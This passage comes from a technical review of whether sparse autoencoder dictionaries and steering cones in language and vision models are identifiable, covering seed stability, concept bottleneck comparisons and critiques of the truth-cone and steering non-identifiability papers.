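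These results make it less plausible that SAE generators are arbitrary, but they do not show that the shared generators are atoms. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and an equal mixture of two orthogonal generators is 45 degrees from each, so the test could count the mixture as a match for either one. Two SAEs can also agree because their training favours the same wrong answer, as the minimum-volume criterion did in the earlier example with a = 0.8.

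The theory does not predict what share of generators should match, so 40 per cent would have fitted it as well as 70 per cent. The tests also do not check that the codes are rich or that the dictionary has an adequate γ. An embedding summarises a whole text, so the results may not carry over to the residual stream, which Peng and colleagues suggest testing next.

### What ordinary SAEs can recover

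Even when only one dictionary fits the data, an SAE may not find it or assign the right codes. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode. They prove that the true generators minimise its reconstruction error in the limit where the chance that any given concept is active approaches zero, so that nearly every input that contains any concept contains only one. In that limit, the true generators are the only solution that minimises the error if the SAE has the right number of generators.

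Their theorem also requires that no two generators have a positive dot product. The encoder then gives every absent concept a score of zero or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. But at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this requirement, so the theorem cannot apply to true dictionaries as large as the ones researchers usually train SAEs to recover.

Two of their examples show what happens when several concepts are active. In the first, two concepts have exactly opposite generators and codes of 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE returns 0.2 and 0. No method could do better from this activation alone, because the two contributions partly cancel, so both sets of codes produce the same vector. In the second, three generators lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with codes of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which does not reconstruct the activation. The codes 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would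 reconstruct it exactly, so the error is partly due to the encoder.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, identify another limit of the encoder. A single ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out exactly the inputs with a concept only if a flat boundary separates their activations from all the others. In the example with three rays, activations at 45 degrees lie between those at 10 and 80 degrees. If the lengths on each ray vary widely, no single ReLU unit can pick out the middle concept, even though its generator is identifiable. An encoder that keeps only the largest score can, because it compares the three directions.

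*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different training algorithm, which adjusts each hidden unit's threshold until the unit is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. The paper proves that a simplified version of this algorithm recovers every true generator, even when generators outnumber dimensions. The proof assumes random Gaussian generators, a small fixed limit on the number of active concepts, and concepts of roughly equal frequency.

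Chen and colleagues also require that concepts rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contain any particular other concept must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of concepts. With 65,536 concepts, that share must be far below 0.4 per cent, which rules out hierarchies and most pairs of related concepts. In simulations, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√n.

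The proof also requires a very wide SAE, with at least about n³ hidden units if each input contains three equally strong concepts, although a few times n were enough in simulations. The theorem guarantees a matching unit for every true generator, but the SAE may also have units that match none. Someone who finds a cone in such an SAE would therefore still not know whether the cone's generators are true ones.

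Nelson and colleagues list three limitations of an ordinary SAE. Its codes cannot be negative, which encourages the nearly opposite pairs of generators mentioned above. Its training does nothing to keep sets of generators far from linear dependence. And its encoder, which is linear apart from the final step that selects the active codes, may be too simple to find the best sparse code. They also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different generators on some of the same inputs.

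They then give conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree on both generators and codes. Besides their version of richness, the SAEs need a small reconstruction error on almost every input and dictionaries that nearly preserve the lengths of sparse codes. The dictionary condition applies only to the combinations of generators found in pairs of actual inputs, so one can estimate from data how well it holds. In practice, reconstruction errors are much too large. For activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the typical error of a standard SAE was about 40 per cent of the activation's length.

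The improved SAE allows negative codes, penalises nearly dependent generators and uses a five-step encoder. On synthetic data with 4,096 true generators in 768 dimensions, separate runs of it agreed almost perfectly, while runs of a standard SAE agreed poorly. However, the true codes in this test were both positive and negative, which put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error but made separate runs agree less.

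The improved SAE also no longer models a cone, because it allows negative codes. Each generator then represents a line through the origin instead of a ray, and the theorem determines it only up to sign. Even if the generators were stable, we would not know from them which direction along each line represents the concept.

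## Checking a recovered cone by retraining and by comparison with labelled concepts

The theorems so far put conditions on the true codes, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore check a recovered cone indirectly, either by fitting the model again to see whether it gives the same generators or by comparing the generators with directions learned from human labels.

### The retraining test

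The first check is to refit the model several times, changing one thing at a time. A new random seed changes only the starting point. A new subsample shows whether the cone depends on a few activations. In the earlier example with the outlier F, successive projection returns the same wrong edge on every run with the full data, but it returns the right one on a subsample without F. A new dictionary size shows which generators split or merge as r changes.

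The Hungarian algorithm can then pair the generators of two fits one to one so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The cosine should keep its sign, because a generator and its negative are not interchangeable in a cone. Looking at the whole distribution of similarities also helps, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the generators match exactly and the rest are orthogonal to their partners, or that every generator is 60 degrees from its partner.

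The next step compares the cones as sets, because two fits can produce the same cone even if their interior generators differ. For each generator in one fit, nonnegative least squares finds the closest nonnegative combination of the other fit's generators. The angle between the generator and that combination measures how far the generator lies outside the other cone. The same calculation is then repeated with the two fits swapped. For a large dictionary, each combination should use only a few generators, because the full set can produce a cone that fills the space, which would make every angle zero.

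The final step is to run the same comparisons on random dictionaries of the same size, because chance similarity depends heavily on the number of dimensions. After the best pairing, the average absolute cosine is about 0.6 for two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions, and about 0.14 for two random sets of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

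Two exact fits with different generators prove that the generators are not unique under the model. SAEs never fit exactly, so their disagreements are harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the data lie on three rays at 10, 45 and 80 degrees, with equally many activations of unit length on each. With three generators and one active per input, only one dictionary fits exactly. But a training run can get stuck with one generator at 10 degrees, one at 62.5 covering both of the other rays, and a third that is never active and so never moves. Another run can get stuck with generators at 27.5 and 80 degrees and a third that is never active. Both runs have the same error, about 6 per cent of the activations' squared length, and they disagree because of poor optimisation. Equal errors can therefore show non-uniqueness only if they are the lowest possible, and for a real SAE nobody knows the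 lowest possible error.

Runs can agree because they share a bias. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six generators can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine generators, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours them. Training could then recover the same nine from every seed, although the network uses six. The nine produce a narrower cone, which contains no direction for "blue" alone. Refitting with six generators could reveal the mistake, but running more seeds would not.

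### How many generators return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 generators on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. A generator counted as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same generator in the other SAE by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 per cent of generators were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 generators trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

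With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the generators in an average run had no match in any of the other eight runs. Some of these had clear meanings, so a generator can be interpretable without being repeatable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest generator in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compares 96 runs of TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest codes, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 generators, with 64 active per input. On average, a generator reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, again at a cosine of 0.7. About 52 per cent were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10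 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The unstable generators were active less often and mostly responded to surface features such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing the unstable generators damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much higher consistency is achievable than earlier studies suggested. Their score is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, far above chance. This is compatible with the 42 per cent, because an average can be high while many pairs fall below a threshold. The SAEs for Pythia-160M also had half as many generators as those that gave the 42 per cent, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues tried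 several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest consistency, so 0.82 is closer to a maximum than to a typical result. The score also ignores signs, so it would count a generator and its negative as a perfect match.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most repeatable:

| Type of SAE | Stable generators, Gerasimov and colleagues | Unstable generators, Gerasimov and colleagues | Average cosine, Song and colleagues |
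|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52% | 10% | 0.82 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each code) | 62% | 3% | 0.49 |
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the codes | 81% | 0.3% | 0.47 |

Paulo and Belrose also found the ReLU type more stable than TopK. One likely reason Song and colleagues found the opposite is that many generators in their ReLU SAEs were almost never active. These generators stay close to their random starting points, which lowers the average stability. In the GPT-2 study, the ReLU type was more stable but explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Ranking the two types by stability alone would therefore have put the less accurate description first.

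### Whether the disagreement comes from the data or the training

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to local optima, as in the example with three rays. Longer training increased the overlap in their experiments, which fits this explanation. But in the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable generators levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to remove them all.

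Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreement arises within shared subspaces, where different runs choose different generators. They tested this with 100 known generators in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight generators. The SAEs recovered the 80 generators outside the plane in almost every run, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the earlier condition for unique sparse codes, which the generators in the plane violate because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. However, further analysis of the inputs partly recovered the 20 generators, so the data contained information about them that the SAEs had not used, and at least some of the disagreement came from the method.

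In GPT-2, the unstable generators spanned similar subspaces in different runs. But these subspaces had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so they confined the generators far less than the plane did in the synthetic data. The result supports claims about a broad region of activation space more than claims about particular cones within it.

Agreement between runs can also be low when the SAEs recover the true generators well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 generators on synthetic data made from 80. The best matches to the true generators had an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Each SAE had twice as many generators as it needed, so it could represent the same concept in several slightly different ways.

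In another of their synthetic tests, with 16 true generators in eight dimensions, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 for recovering the generators and the ReLU SAE scored 0.63. The ReLU score is close to the 0.6 expected from random directions, though without that baseline it could be mistaken for partial success. Song and colleagues also warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that the SAE allows too few active generators, in which case all the runs find the same incomplete set.

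As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, so the training method alone does not explain the agreement on the real network. Automatic descriptions of the generators still scored well on the random network, so those scores would not have revealed the instability.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of generators canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no generator in the set breaks down into simpler ones. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 generators and added generators from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a generator reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information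 and the added generator duplicated it.

Adding generators from the 1,536-generator SAE to the 768-generator SAE tended to reduce the error when the added generators had a cosine below 0.7 to every existing one. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Adding more similar generators tended to increase the error. Some generators in the larger SAEs also closely resembled several generators in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

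To test whether the first SAE's generators were atomic, they trained a second SAE on them. It broke a generator for "Einstein" into directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If such a decomposition is exact and nonnegative, the generator lies inside the cone of the simpler directions and is not one of its edges. But a decomposition can also exist because related concepts have similar directions, even if the network does not build one from the others. The same doubts about uniqueness also apply to the second SAE. These results show that larger dictionaries do not simply add new concepts to a fixed list, but they do not establish which dictionary size is correct.

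### Making the generators more stable

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) designed the model in *Archetypal SAE* to learn similar dictionaries each time it is trained. For ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision network, the average similarity between dictionaries from four runs was only about 0.5. They interpret this to mean that roughly half the concepts reappeared and the other half were new, but the same average could also result from weaker matches across all the concepts.

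The archetypal SAE requires every generator to be a weighted average of activations in the data, so each generator lies in the data's convex hull. A relaxed version allows small departures from the hull. The archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods and reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs.

To find the true cone, the constraint relies on separability, meaning that some activations lie on each of the cone's edges. Nonnegative combinations of points in the data's convex hull stay inside its conic hull, so the archetypal cone can't be wider than the data's cone, although the true cone can be. In the earlier example in the plane, the true edges are at 10 and 80 degrees, but every archetypal solution that fits exactly puts its edges on the outermost activations, at 20 and 70 degrees. All such runs therefore return the same wrong cone. The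 relaxed version can move the edges outward, but the fit is already perfect, so it can't be used to determine how far they should go.

Centring the activations weakens the constraint further, because their conic hull then fills the space they span. It still limits the lengths of the generators but no longer rules out any direction.

Repeatability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returned the individual neurons as generators would return the same result every time. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether their dictionaries recover the directions that a classifier uses and whether they separate synthetic mixtures of images. They report that the relaxed version produced more structured representations across their tests. The mixture test is more relevant here because the researchers know what went into each image, but it cannot show that the network's activations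 contain pure inputs for natural concepts.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled generators from several runs, removed near duplicates, and used those most likely to reappear in another run to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, but some of its generators had moved towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions were useful for reconstruction. Pooling cannot correct a bias shared by all the runs.

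### Comparing an SAE with a concept bottleneck model

Human labels provide a reference outside the SAE. Rocchi and colleagues trained an SAE and a concept bottleneck model on the same layer of a vision network. For each labelled concept, the bottleneck model computes a score between 0 and 1 by taking the dot product of the activation and a weight vector, adding an offset and applying an S-shaped function. The weight vectors are the model's concept directions. A linear classifier then predicts the image's class from the scores alone.

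The experiments used three networks (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2) and two collections of images. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, provided 168 concepts, and ImageNet provided 3,545. Rocchi and colleagues do not expect every SAE generator to match a label, because an SAE should also find concepts that nobody labelled. They ask instead whether a few SAE generators can combine to rebuild each labelled direction. Their four main measures are:

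- **Coverage.** For each labelled direction v, find the closest nonnegative combination v̂ of SAE generators, with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Coverage is the total squared length of the v̂ divided by that of the v. Without the penalty, a single direction at an angle φ of up to 90 degrees from the cone scores cos²φ, which is 1 inside the cone and 0.75 at 30 degrees.
- **Geometric alignment.** For each SAE generator, take the largest absolute correlation with any labelled direction, then average over the generators.
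- **Activation alignment.** Do the same with the codes, comparing which images activate each SAE generator and each labelled concept.
- **R².** Fit a linear map from all the SAE codes to the bottleneck model's concept scores, and report the share of their variance that it predicts.

In practice, the two alignment measures average over the 20 best matches instead of using only the best one.

A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another. Two generators 10 degrees either side of a labelled direction can rebuild it exactly, so coverage is 1 although neither generator matches it. R² can be 1 even when the match is much worse. Suppose there are 100 independent concepts, each present in half the images, and each SAE code is the sum of all 100 concept codes plus one extra unit of its own concept. A linear map can recover every concept exactly, so R² is 1, but the correlation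 between an SAE code and its own concept is only 0.20. In general, replacing the codes H with Q⁻¹H for an invertible Q leaves R² unchanged, so R² cannot reveal the mixing that a uniqueness test needs to detect.

### Why random dictionaries had higher coverage

As a sanity check, Rocchi and colleagues compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones whose generators were random:

| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
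|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, CUB | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries had much higher coverage because their cones were wider. These SAEs had twice as many generators as dimensions, and by Wendel's formula a random cone of that size has an even chance of filling the whole space. If it did, it would contain every labelled direction, and only the penalty on the coefficients would keep coverage below 1. Rocchi and colleagues measured how well each cone covered the other's generators. The random cones scored 0.51 to 0.63 on the trained generators, and the trained cones scored 0.10 to 0.45 on the random ones. Their proof that a random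 dictionary must cover at least as much as a trained one assumes that the random cone fully contains the trained cone, but these scores show only approximate containment.

Training can narrow a cone greatly while barely changing the angles between its generators. The median angle was 90 degrees for random generators and about 88 degrees for those trained on CUB. If this small difference comes from one shared direction, each trained generator has a component of about 0.18 along it, compared with typically about 0.02 for a random generator in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50. Nearly all the trained generators would then lie on the same side of the space, so their cone could not fill it.

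Coverage can also be low when the SAE's dictionary is correct, because the bottleneck model's directions are probe weights, which are trained to read concepts from activations but not to reconstruct the activations. In the earlier example with generators at 40 and 50 degrees, the best readouts point at −40 and 130 degrees. Each is 80 degrees outside the cone, so the correct dictionary has a coverage of only 0.03, while a random dictionary whose cone fills the plane has a coverage of 1.

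A fairer baseline for coverage keeps the trained SAE and replaces the labelled directions with random ones. On CUB with ResNet-50, this reduced coverage from 0.25 to 0.10, so the trained cone was closer to the labelled directions than to random ones. The comparison with a random dictionary had obscured this difference.

Coverage also rises when a larger dictionary widens the cone. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, increasing the dictionary from 2,048 to 16,384 generators raised coverage from 0.03 to 0.94. Geometric alignment fell from 0.126 to 0.117, so the individual generators had not moved closer to the labelled concepts.

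R² distinguished trained from random dictionaries in every case, because trained codes carry more information about the labelled concepts. The gap was much clearer on ImageNet than on CUB, probably because CUB has only 11,788 images, split about evenly between training and testing, and a linear map from thousands of codes can fit a set of that size well by chance. With 8,192 generators on ResNet-50, R² on CUB reached exactly 1.

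Archetypal SAEs are more stable, but the same measures of agreement with human labels give little evidence that they are closer to the truth. On CUB with ResNet-50, coverage was 0.54 for the archetypal type, 0.25 for TopK and 0.73 for ReLU. The average of geometric and activation alignment was 0.09 for the archetypal type, 0.08 for TopK and 0.11 for ReLU.

Rocchi and colleagues describe the labels as a partial reference, not ground truth. The scores depend on which concepts people chose to label. In a test with photographs of huskies and wolves, the coverage of one fixed SAE fell from 0.71 to 0.57 when they cut the number of labelled concepts from 70 to 35. Even perfect coverage would not determine the cone, because every wider cone would contain the same labelled directions.

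## Whether steering experiments can single out a cone

The checks so far test how well a dictionary describes activations, but the evidence for a cone of steering directions is how the model's behaviour changes when we steer along them.

Wollschläger and colleagues introduced concept cones of this kind and reported refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The truth cones of Yu and colleagues are easier to analyse because the model answers only "Yes" or "No".

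### The truth-cone experiment

The model reads a short statement about a city, a chemical symbol or an animal and says whether it is true. Yu and colleagues require two properties of a direction r. Adding αr should flip more answers from "No" to "Yes" as α grows, and ablating r should turn correct "Yes" answers into "No". The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- **Addition.** The average of −log P(Yes) on false statements, after adding r.
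- **Ablation.** The average of −log P(No) on true statements, after ablating r.
- **Retention.** The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the normal and the altered model on 30-token continuations of general instructions.

The generators must be orthonormal, meaning they have unit length and meet at right angles. To test a finished cone, Yu and colleagues drew 64 random nonnegative combinations of its generators and intervened with each. The score is the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after ablation, averaged over the 64 directions.

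| Dimensions | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

Side effects were small, with an average KL divergence between 0.026 and 0.045 on general instructions. But the search found no meaningful cone for sentiment, and for toxicity it had no valid single direction to start from.

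Yu and colleagues conclude that extra dimensions generally help, but no model scored higher with several dimensions than with one. The search can also miss good cones, as it did for Qwen 3B. That model's four-dimensional cone averaged 78.9 per cent, and some two-dimensional cones inside it must do about as well, because their directions make up the larger cone. The 45.1 per cent score for two dimensions is therefore a failure of the search and isn't evidence of a limit in the model. Gemma 2B's fall to 27.1 per cent could have the same cause.

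A high average can also be misleading, because drawing coefficients uniformly puts most samples near the middle of the cone. In five dimensions, a typical sample is a little under 30 degrees from the central axis, while the generators are 63.4 degrees from it. The chance that any of the 64 samples comes within 20 degrees of a generator is about 30 per cent, so a perfect score is little evidence about the cone's edges.

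The cone might also represent agreement rather than truth. A direction that makes the model favour "Yes" regardless of the statement would pass both tests, since the model only has to answer "Yes" to false statements when the direction is added and "No" to true ones when it is ablated. Yu and colleagues got similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, but a general tendency to affirm could also explain that. A better control would be to instruct the model to answer "No" when the statement is true. Adding a truth direction should then make "No" more likely, while adding an agreement direction should still make "Yes" more likely.

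### Smaller cones and rotated cones

As noted earlier, every narrower cone inside a working steering cone also works. Requiring orthonormal generators hides this ambiguity. Two nonnegative combinations of orthonormal generators are orthogonal only if they have no generator in common, so the requirement alone prevents a five-dimensional cone of this type from containing a smaller five-dimensional cone of the same type.

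Even among cones with orthonormal generators, many can pass the same tests. Suppose the directions that work form a round cone with a unit vector a along its axis. Place N orthonormal generators b₁, …, b_N evenly around the axis, so that a = (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N. Each generator then has a cosine of 1/√N with a. A nonnegative combination with coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N has the cosine

(λ₁ + … + λ_N) / (√N · √(λ₁² + … + λ_N²)),

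which is never below 1/√N, because the sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the square root of the sum of their squares. The whole cone therefore fits inside the round one if the half-angle of the round cone is at least arccos(1/√N), or 63.4 degrees for N = 5.

Rotating the generators about the axis leaves all these cosines unchanged, so the rotated cone works just as well. Qwen 7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, which leaves 14,322 free parameters in the positions of five such generators. If the half-angle is larger than 63.4 degrees, the generators can also be unevenly spaced, so the set of possible positions is even larger.

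### How one readout can produce a five-dimensional cone

We would expect the simplest possible mechanism to produce a round cone of working directions. Let s be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", before it converts the scores to probabilities. Assume that s changes linearly with the activation, and in the same way for every statement. Then adding αr to the activation changes s by α(g·r), where g is a fixed vector called the readout.

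For a false statement, s starts at a negative value −m. If r has unit length and makes an angle θ with g, adding αr flips the answer when α‖g‖cos θ exceeds m. A direction flips every answer when cos θ exceeds τ = m_max/(α‖g‖), where m_max is the largest m among the false statements. These directions form a round cone about g. Steering along g has the largest effect on s, and τ is the fraction of that effect needed to flip every answer.

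The squared cosines between orthonormal generators and g cannot sum to more than one. If each generator needs a cosine of at least τ with g, the largest possible number of generators is therefore 1/τ², rounded down, and spacing them evenly around g achieves it. Five generators fit when τ is below 1/√5, or about 45 per cent. So if directions with about 45 per cent of the best direction's effect still flip the answer, a search can find a five-dimensional cone in a model that reads truth along one direction.

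| Orthonormal generators | Half-angle needed | Fraction of the best effect that must suffice, addition | The same, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 54.7° | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 63.4° | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 71.6° | 32% | 10% |
| 20 | 77.1° | 22% | 5% |

As long as the response stays linear, doubling the steering strength α halves τ and so quadruples the number of generators that fit. A model with room for exactly five would then have room for 20. A claim about the dimension of a steering cone therefore means little unless the strength is reported. If the only requirement were that the behaviour increases with α, every direction with a positive dot product with g would qualify. These directions fill half the space, and a cone within them could have as many orthonormal generators as the space has dimensions.

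Comparing the cone with random directions does not rule out this mechanism. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with g, which is far too small to flip an answer, so random directions fail the steering test while the cone passes.

A single readout can explain another result that Yu and colleagues take as evidence of richer structure. For Gemma 9B, the first generator of the five-dimensional cone had a cosine of 0.23 with the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and the other four had cosines of about 10⁻⁹ or smaller. They infer that this difference captures only one facet of truth. But cosines that small do not occur by chance, so the procedure almost certainly made those four generators orthogonal to the difference vector. A single readout g can still have a cosine of 0.42 with each of the five generators and with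 the difference vector.

More detailed measurements could test the single-readout explanation. Suppose the five generators b₁, …, b₅, added at the same strength, change s by e₁, …, e₅. If the explanation is right, the direction e₁b₁ + … + e₅b₅ should have the largest effect in the cone, and directions perpendicular to it within the five-dimensional space should have no effect. If all five effects are equal, that direction should change s by √5 times as much as any one generator does. Scores that only count flipped answers cannot capture this difference once they reach 100 per cent.

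### Ablation

Ablating a unit vector b changes s by −(g·b)(b·x), so the effect depends on both the activation x and the readout. Because the effect is the same for b and −b, ablation alone cannot distinguish a cone from its mirror image, and only the addition test determines the signs.

If the ablation happens at one layer, the readout is linear, and the part of x within the span of the generators points along g, the effect is proportional to cos² θ. Each of five evenly spaced generators then has 20 per cent of the effect of ablating the best direction. The condition is weaker than the one for addition if the best direction's effect is well above what is required. If the part of x within the span points in another direction instead, the directions that work for ablation form an elliptical cone centred halfway between that part and g.

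Yu and colleagues ablate at every layer, so the formula describes their experiments only approximately. Removing a direction early changes what later layers compute, and those layers may write to the same direction again before the next ablation. The scores in their table are therefore consistent with the single-readout explanation but do not confirm it.

### Whether models have one readout

For one input and one outcome, the readout exists because any smooth function is nearly linear over small changes. Shafran and Geva (2026) derive it in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* for the total probability of the words that express a concept. The strong assumption is that different inputs share the same readout.

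A linear readout is most plausible near the end of the network. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of steering is approximately the product of the added vector and the unembedding, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token. For a "Yes" or "No" answer, the readout would then be the difference between two rows of that matrix, apart from the effects of normalisation. But the truth cones come from layers about 60 to 75 per cent of the way through the network, with more layers still to come.

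Attention could make the response nonlinear there, since steering might change which tokens the model attends to. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that this matters little for refusal, as holding all attention scores fixed during steering reduced performance by only 8.83 per cent across three model families. With fixed scores, an attention layer is linear in its inputs except for normalisation, so this result supports an approximately linear readout for each input.

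Shafran and Geva's own experiments are evidence against a single readout shared by all inputs. For 50 concepts in four models, they computed the direction that best promoted a concept in each of several contexts. The directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal in early layers and more alike in later layers, though their cosines there still stayed below 0.2 in most models. When a direction from one context was used in another, it achieved at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best local direction there. This evidence is indirect because the directions maximise a correlation with the concept and are not the readouts themselves. The contexts were also open-ended text, which varies much more than a list of statements with the same two possible answers.

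A cone can appear even if the readouts vary a good deal. Suppose many readouts have equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.2. Their average then has a cosine of about 0.45 with each one. Suppose also that five orthonormal generators are placed evenly around this average, and that the parts of the readouts that don't lie along the average are perpendicular to the generators. Each generator would then have about 20 per cent of the best possible effect on every input, so all five would pass a steering test at sufficient strength.

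When readouts vary between inputs, a cone is specific to the inputs used to test it. Shafran and Geva found that the same steering vector could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. Testing on a new kind of input can therefore remove directions from the set that works, and tests of 64 directions on three lists of facts do not show which would remain.

### Vectors that differ but steer alike

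*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a more general argument against uniqueness. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. To first order, adding αv to the activation changes the scores by αJv. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the scores equally, so steering cannot distinguish them.

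The mathematics is correct, but it does not establish that J has a null space. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the activation. Vocabularies are much larger than activation spaces, so J can have full rank, in which case only v₀ = 0 satisfies the equation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is much lower, so J responds only weakly to most directions. An approximate null space gives two vectors similar effects within some range of strengths, but their effects would differ noticeably if v₀ were large enough.

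Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size without using J, by counting the dimensions in which activations vary across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. With 200 prompts, the count cannot exceed 200, even if more dimensions matter. The model may also respond strongly to a direction along which its activations rarely vary. They acknowledge that they did not verify whether the two spaces coincide.

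In their main experiment, they derived steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, added random vectors orthogonal to them, and used classifiers to score the resulting texts. The average effect size (the difference between two mean scores divided by the scores' standard deviation) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. With 100 test prompts, two independent sets of scores with no true difference would give about 0.11 by chance, so the experiment detected almost no effect.

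The size of the perturbation may explain this. The random vectors had unit length, but the steering vectors were not normalised. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees.

A separate test used perturbations as long as the steering vector. They moved the next-token scores between 54 and 105 per cent as far as steering itself did, whereas perturbations in an exact null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perturbations always moved the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length did. But adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation by the length of the steering vector, while replacing the steering vector with a random one moves it by about √2 times as much. The ratio of the first effect on the scores to the second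 would therefore be 0.71 in a model with no null space that was equally sensitive in every direction. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, largely because its steering vectors moved the scores more than random vectors did.

Shafran and Geva also find that random directions affect the output. They estimate that the difference between class averages has only 90 per cent more influence on the output than a random direction of equal length, even though the output's sensitivity is concentrated in 23 to 47 effective dimensions, about one per cent of the space.

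Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two steering vectors, the difference between class averages and the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the differences between their outputs had effect sizes of at most about 0.25. The outputs may be similar because neither vector changed the trait much, since the paper gives no effect size for steered text against unsteered text. The negative cosines add to this doubt, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing a vector with a clear linear effect would reverse the effect.

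In another test, the effect size of the difference between v and the perturbed vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores. But the effect size is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone would lower it.

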